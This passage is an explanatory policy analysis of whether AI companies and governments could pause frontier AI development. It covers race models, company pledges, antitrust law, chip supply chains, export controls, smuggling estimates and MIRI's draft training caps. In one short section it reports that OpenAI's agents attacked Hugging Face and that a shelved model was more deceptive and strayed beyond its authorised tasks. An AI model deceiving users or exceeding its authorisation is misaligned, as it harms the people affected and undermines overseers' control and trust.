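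The more companies there are, the harder it is to justify pausing alone. If ten companies are racing and one stops, the probability of catastrophe may barely change, while the company that stopped still bears the full disadvantage of falling behind. A joint pause also requires each company to trust the other nine.

### What published models and an experiment add

In the best-known model of an AI race, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, companies choose how careful to be instead of choosing whether to pause or race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each company has a certain capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system does not cause a disaster.

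The result depends on "enmity", or *e*, which measures how much a company minds losing. At 0, it is just as happy to see a rival win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by taking less care, and would want to. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. The danger is therefore greatest when the competitors are close in capability and hate losing to each other.

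*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. The firms race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high, much as in the two cases above. They also find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

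Some evidence also comes from people playing such a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants were not running AI companies, and the race was deliberately simple. Still, the result suggests that the disadvantage of falling behind strongly influences people's choices, and that restraint by one player can encourage restraint by the other.

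The second of these points supports an objection to the whole picture. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the race to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject that model, partly because racing makes one's opponents more likely to race. If a company's choice influences its rival's, the two columns of the table are no longer independent. If the rival always copied the company, the company would be choosing between −2 and −20, and should pause even at *D* = 200. Real rivals don't copy so reliably, but a pause by a leading company could still achieve more than its direct effect on risk.

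### What the companies have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading developers said they could not slow down alone. Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get things right, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too. But Amodei said it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma.

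Hassabis's words fit the assurance game better. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied, "I think so." If he meant it, confidence that the others would pause would be enough for him. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his full answer, along with the journalist Robert Wright's sceptical comment that this is easy to say when no one expects the others to agree. Hassabis also said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use without at least some minimum standards worldwide, which is a more demanding condition than a deal among his US competitors.

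Anthropic put a similar argument into company policy a month later, in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that commitment and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

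This is a stronger claim than the one in the game, where a lone pause reduces the danger from 10% to 9%. Anthropic is saying that pausing alone could increase the danger, in which case *p1* would be higher than *p2* and no value of *D* could justify it. That could be true if the company that stopped was much more careful than the one that took its place. But every developer can believe that it is the more careful one, and if they all do, none will stop.

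Anthropic did not drop delay altogether. In an appendix on competitors it makes two conditional commitments about its most capable models:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it can.

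Neither commitment covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation in which Bourgon expects companies to fail. Version 3.4, which Anthropic published in July, still included the appendix.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. This explanation supports Bourgon's claim, but it was also convenient for a company dropping a burdensome promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that withdrawing them openly was better than breaking them silently.

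In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the essay that called for the option of a pause. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say they expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did too, and if developers could verify that the others had really stopped. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark accept that one lab could pause immediately, but say this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change who was in front.

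A critic's blog had already described that offer in June as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* repeated the line when commenting on the company's later actions. This criticism of the pledge is fair. A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until someone meets the condition, so it is little evidence of how the company would behave if verification existed.

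### What they have done

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says none paused because they could not be confident that the others would follow. The letter alone is weak evidence for that explanation, since companies that saw little danger would have ignored it anyway.

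Companies do sometimes slow down, as OpenAI did in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns tasks by trial and error. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the company also slowed its wider development work and paused work on its next Astra model. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters article, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

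No government ordered any of this, and it must have cost OpenAI something. The decision shows that a company can hold back a flawed product during a race. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also bad for business, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop it. It would be harder for a company to hold back a model that works well on the grounds that the whole field is moving too fast, and this case doesn't show that a company would do so. Shelving a release also doesn't stop development, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

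Anthropic came closer to passing that test. On 30 November Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety had not progressed enough by January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

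Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Those figures suggest that a leading company pausing alone would lose part of its lead in six weeks, and would fall behind if it paused for a year. In the game, *F* is a single number, but in reality it rises with the length of the pause, so a company may be willing to stop for weeks but not for years.

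The delay may have postponed the danger by much less than its own length. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, as did everyone else's work. The group's response to the essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls it a step in the right direction. But Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. If he is wrong and a year or two of extra work would be enough, companies could do more of that work by themselves.

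Outsiders also have to take the delay on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start, and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, the company released products, including two new models on 9 November. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore a real concession, but a rival could not rely on it when deciding whether to slow down as well.

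Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. An index provider was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so no one can say how much of the rise was due to the announcement. The same report quotes Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants it to slow down instead. He has gone further alone than any other executive, but he also wants the government to help, through laws that would block the training of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had kept up.

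Amodei has another answer to the coordination problem, which he calls the "race to the top". When a company adopts a responsible practice, customers and recruits reward it, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In September, for example, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI.

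Leading by example works best for practices that barely slow a company down, such as admitting evaluators. A long pause makes it harder for a company to attract customers and recruits with better models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set its example, and so encourages others to race too.

### Could the companies make a deal?

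If companies acting alone would pause for only a few weeks, the alternative to government intervention is an agreement among them. OpenAI proposed one on the day Amodei's essay came out. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to collaborate but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The two companies seem willing to negotiate but do not yet agree on what to limit.

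In an older promise of this kind, OpenAI's charter said the company would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the pledge and notes that people inside the labs nonetheless worry that cooperation will get them into trouble with competition regulators.

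It is reasonable to worry that a joint pause could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without hearing any justification. Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that a joint pause has the form of such an agreement, because competitors promise each other to stop developing and releasing products.

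He illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. It is high if they sign a formal pact, and somewhere in between if each contracts separately with a common auditor. But the commitments, notification, checks and penalties that would keep companies to a pause would also prove in court that they had made an agreement.

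Companies that agree to pause may not escape antitrust liability by citing safety. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a pause designed to prevent a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

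Such litigation has already begun. In September 2026, nine days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit shows that companies can be taken to court over an alleged slowdown agreement before federal prosecutors object, though it does not establish that the four had an agreement or that one would be illegal.

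Officials have distinguished between cooperating on safety and agreeing on speed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reviews their statements and finds that current and former enforcers generally see no need for a special antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". A 2014 policy already allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, and they could share warnings about dangerous models in a similar way. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for his company to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. Each company may also slow its own work, but a coordinated slowdown raises greater antitrust concerns because it affects output and release dates.

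The government could remove the obstacle in several ways. The agencies could issue guidelines on when a pause would be lawful, although these would not bind private plaintiffs. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Congress could grant an exemption, which AI companies had requested by October, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors, but he also thinks it is the least likely in the near term.

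These options match the two versions of the game. If companies would keep a joint pause once they could trust each other, permission and verification might be enough. If each would still gain by racing, permission is useless without a duty to pause and penalties for breaking it. Bourgon is close to right about American companies, since a binding pause would be legally risky without some government action. But that action could be a narrow waiver, a much smaller role for government than he has in mind. An American waiver would not bind developers in China, and rivalry between the two countries makes their participation a separate problem.

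### Who gains from a pause

Many people suspect that the leading companies want a pause because they are leading. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology behind an antitrust waiver. Mistral objected to a slowdown for much the same reason.

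Anthropic attracts most of this suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale days before publishing the June essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

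A small change to the game shows how the charge could be true. Suppose one company is ahead, and a joint pause is worth an extra 5 to it because the pause keeps its challengers behind. At *D* = 200 it previously preferred racing to a joint pause, by 2 to −2. Now the pause is worth 3, so the company will support it for commercial reasons, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed. A company that is behind would lose its chance to catch up, so it needs a larger *D* before it will join. Neither a leader's support for a pause nor a follower's refusal is therefore good evidence of how seriously that company takes the danger.

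There is also evidence on the other side. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Amodei and Clark were not faking it. A firm interested only in keeping its lead would also have little reason to give up part of it for a delay that its competitors had not agreed to match. The 1,224 employees who asked for tools to pace AI development came from competing companies, including some that were behind. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

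Even a self-interested company can be right that a pause would reduce the danger. Its self-interest matters more in deciding how strict the pause should be, whom it covers and when it ends, because leading companies would benefit from rules that they can meet and their challengers cannot. Anthropic itself says in its scaling policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are good enough.

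## The chips, factories and data centres governments could control

A law against training frontier models binds only the companies a government can reach. Bourgon responds that every developer, wherever it is, depends on the same scarce hardware. Anyone can copy software or carry an idea across a border, but AI chips are physical goods that very few companies can make. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's most important machines come only from ASML. This is the Dutch company that Bourgon mentioned to Lusa without naming it.

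The main links outside China are:

| Step | Main companies | Governments with the most direct authority |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States, and any country that hosts the buildings |

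### From a Dutch factory to a data centre

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on the wafer, one layer at a time. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, which fit more transistors (the switches that do the computing) into the same area. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths at least 14 times as long.

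Only ASML makes EUV machines. In its 2025 tax report, ASML says it assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines in Veldhoven, with some modules coming from its factories in the US, Germany, South Korea, China and Taiwan, and usually ships new machines to customers straight from the Netherlands. The Dutch government can therefore stop a delivery before it leaves the country. It began restricting exports of certain advanced systems in 2023 and later widened the restrictions, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASML Delivers Record 2025 Profit as AI Driven Chip Demand Accelerates*.

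Bourgon is right that a single Dutch company makes the critical machine, but a chip factory needs many other machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, lists Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US and Tokyo Electron in Japan among the makers of tools that etch, coat and inspect chips. This helps his argument, because the US and Japanese governments could also hold up a new factory.

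Machines that customers already own are harder to control. ASML sold 300 new lithography systems in 2025, and about a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading machines already in use. If a government cut off this support, existing factories would probably deteriorate over time, but they would not stop at once.

The next step is manufacturing, and Bourgon's claim that "essentially" one company in Taiwan does it is well supported. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and an anonymous online guide, The Machine Behind AI, also lists Google's and Microsoft's own AI chips as TSMC products. Even Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 contained processors that TSMC had made, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI.

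Intel and Samsung also have the tools. heise online's *Lithography systems* names both among ASML's customers, and both run advanced factories. TSMC's position depends on its skill at producing working chips in large numbers, which competitors could eventually match. If governments restricted TSMC alone, some of its business would move to Intel and Samsung, so any agreement would have to include the US and South Korea. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona, where American law applies directly.

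American law also reaches TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because the US claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American technology. Under US rules, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a rule in November narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption when the US has not approved or authorised the chip's designer.

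MIRI's summary lists memory as another bottleneck, though Bourgon did not mention it to Lusa. An AI processor sits idle if data does not reach it fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, supplies that data. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM is now so scarce that even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory in its flagship chip for next year, according to Epoch AI.

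Bourgon's "three companies" are the chip designers, and this is where he simplifies most. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares the computing capacity each company shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
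|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

The top three companies account for 92% of the total, so three is a fair approximation, but there is no good reason to count AMD and leave out Amazon. The four largest are all American and together account for 97%, which matters more for Bourgon's argument. The rise of Google's and Amazon's chips has weakened Nvidia's hold on the market, but the market is still within the US government's reach.

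Most of the finished chips go to a few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The US government could therefore enforce a pause on either developer directly or through the companies that supply its hardware. Google would be a different case because it designs its own chips, owns more computing capacity than any other company and trains frontier models itself.

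### A small city for many months

Bourgon told Lusa that a training data centre uses as much power as a small city or country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* allows a rough check. It estimates that the world's AI chips had a total capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents and would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice New York City's average consumption. That is about two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, before cooling and other equipment, which is close to the roughly 0.6 kilowatts that New York uses for each of its 8.5 million or so people.

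On these figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses as much power as a city of roughly 110,000 people. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. If all of them ran at once, they would use as much power as 750,000 New Yorkers, more people than live in Malta or Luxembourg. "Small city" is therefore accurate, and "small country" is fair for the very smallest countries.

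His claim that training takes many months is more doubtful. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of full speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, then

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A run of 10^25 operations, a size that about 30 models had exceeded by 2025 according to MIRI's summary, would take three days. A single run lasts many months only if it is several times larger than 10^26 operations or the data centre is smaller. A developer may still keep a data centre busy all year with experiments and with serving customers, but in that case a high electricity bill does not show that it is training a new frontier model. The building is easy to find, while an inspector would have to look inside to know what the chips are doing.

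### Export controls as a working example

Governments already use these bottlenecks, though for a different purpose. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The bureau tightened the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2024. These controls are meant to keep China behind and do nothing to slow American companies at home.

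The controls have greatly limited China's computing capacity but have had much less effect on the quality of its models. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had only about 9% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Limits on hardware can therefore slow a determined country without stopping it, at least when it can rent chips abroad and learn from what others publish.

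The rules long left a gap for renting: a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could pay a data centre in Malaysia, for example, to run its programs on one. The US moved to close the gap in November 2026 with a rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the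 threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. Its most important feature for a pause is that it can apply to chips already installed abroad. If a foreign data centre starts giving a Chinese company this much computing power, its operator needs American permission, even if the original sale was legal. The operator must also check who its customers are and who owns them. A government that wanted to limit training would need much the same control over how people use chips after buying them.

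It is not certain that the US has this power. The bureau used to advise that export law did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it that authority. Someone could challenge the rule in court on those grounds. Even if the rule stood, the government would need a law other than export law to order Google to stop training a model in the US.

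A government can also relax its controls whenever its priorities change. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence to export the H20, one of Nvidia's chips for China. It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

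On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed the size of that opening. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau had approved more than 879,000, including some for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. But none of the chips had arrived by May, and a Commerce official said in July that shipments were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

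An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips had the computing capacity of at least 879,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s this year. In about six months, American officials agreed to let China buy about as much computing capacity as Huawei is expected to make this year. A government that controls a bottleneck in the chip supply can limit other countries' computing capacity only while it is willing to block sales.

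### Chips already sold, and chips that slip through

Even a complete stop to chip production would not pause frontier AI, because existing chips keep working for years. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could carry out the 29-day run described above, using less than 1% of the 15 million that Epoch AI counted. To enforce a pause, governments would therefore have to control how existing chips are used, since factory controls can only stop the stock from growing.

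The world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the 15 million Epoch had counted worldwide. Each year of delay gives governments far more hardware to track, which supports Bourgon's preference for starting early. Most of the hardware still goes to a few large owners, so finding it may not get harder at the same rate.

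Some chips go to buyers whom governments cannot easily see. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch's researchers estimated the number in two ways. The first started with cases in indictments and news investigations, in which almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had allegedly gone missing or reached the wrong buyer. The researchers adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, with a central guess that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, and arrived at 530,000. The second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China's grey market and how many chips each one handles, was 700,000.

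The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the true figure could easily be half or twice the estimate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025), whose method Epoch AI partly followed, had estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Much of the smuggling may run through a few large schemes. In the biggest known case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. The penalties look small by comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Bureau of Industry and Security had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over smuggled chip technology in 12 months. More than half was a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment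 to China through a Korean subsidiary.

Losing 3% of the world's chips does little damage to a policy meant to keep a rival behind, but it matters more for a pause, because 660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for six of those 100,000-chip data centres. The smugglers' customers would still have to bring the chips together, connect them and find as much power as a small city uses. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, far fewer than a frontier data centre needs. Unless a government helps to hide it, a secret project is therefore much harder to build from smuggled chips than one would expect from the total.

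### China's own supply chain

China's government has authority over a separate supply of chips. Huawei designs them, SMIC manufactures the processors and CXMT makes memory. If China joined an agreement, its government could restrict these companies as the US government could restrict Nvidia. The effect of an agreement without China would depend on how much these companies can produce.

Huawei's output of AI chips is still small by American standards. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip has roughly half the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the total computing power of the chips it makes comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its software is also immature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went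 back to Nvidia.

Lithography is one cause of the gap. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to use DUV light and expose the same layer several times, slightly shifted each time, to print fine patterns, which is slower and spoils more chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, while TSMC takes around three for similar technology. Epoch AI thinks China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and that through 2030 TSMC will fit roughly twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area.

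DUV machines are easier to get. China bought 33% of the machines ASML sold in 2025, down from 41% the year before, and grey-market suppliers have reportedly upgraded some of the older ones, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC can therefore keep adding capacity, even though it can't print finer patterns. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that manufacturing would no longer limit Huawei.

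High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and Chinese suppliers who are only starting to produce HBM in volume. If it used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11%.

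These percentages show how much more one side has than the other, which matters in a race, but a pause depends on absolute amounts. Huawei should produce 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, nearly nine times as many as the 100,000-chip example needs, although some of its chips are better suited to running models than training them. So export controls alone can make China's frontier work slower and more expensive, but they can't impose a pause. That would require China's agreement or much harsher pressure.

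### How long the concentration may last

Epoch AI's forecast suggests that the US and its allies will keep most of their advantage until about 2030. After that, their lead is harder to predict. Huawei plans to stack layers of processors to fit more transistors into a chip without finer printing. It intends to use the technique in its AI chips from 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship something similar. Export controls do not cover much of the equipment for the basic two-layer version, and Chinese companies are strong at packaging chips together.

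In an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about as many in one year as the 15 million it recently counted worldwide.

Using the bottleneck may also end it sooner. Export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, and their work on those chips exposes faults that Huawei can fix. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. A country that no longer buys American chips legally has less to lose when the US threatens to withhold them. China might have built its own industry anyway, and its developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, so the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers as well as encouraging a competitor.

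The concentration therefore gives governments more power over a pause if the US and China both want it than if one tries to force it on the other. If both agreed, each could restrict the companies under its own authority, and the growth of Huawei and SMIC would matter much less.

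## How a limit on training would work, and how technical progress weakens it

Even if the US and Chinese governments both wanted a pause, they would have to decide exactly what to forbid. Bourgon gave Lusa no figures. The most detailed version of his idea is his institute's draft agreement, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out and explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They thank Bourgon for feedback but note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the result, so the numbers are MIRI's rather than his.

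### The terms of the draft agreement

The draft is built around a training cap, a legal limit on the training compute that a model may use. It sets a stricter limit for post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a text predictor into something that follows instructions, writes code or works through problems step by step. MIRI summarises the limits as follows:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
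| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at monitored sites |

A developer who wants to train a model in the middle range applies to the Coalition Technical Body, an international agency that the agreement would create. The developer hands over its code and an estimate of the total compute, and lets the agency's staff examine the training data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. The agency then monitors the run, and can ask for data about the model or pause training if it finds something alarming. It can also authorise certain specialised runs, such as those for narrow medical or safety purposes.

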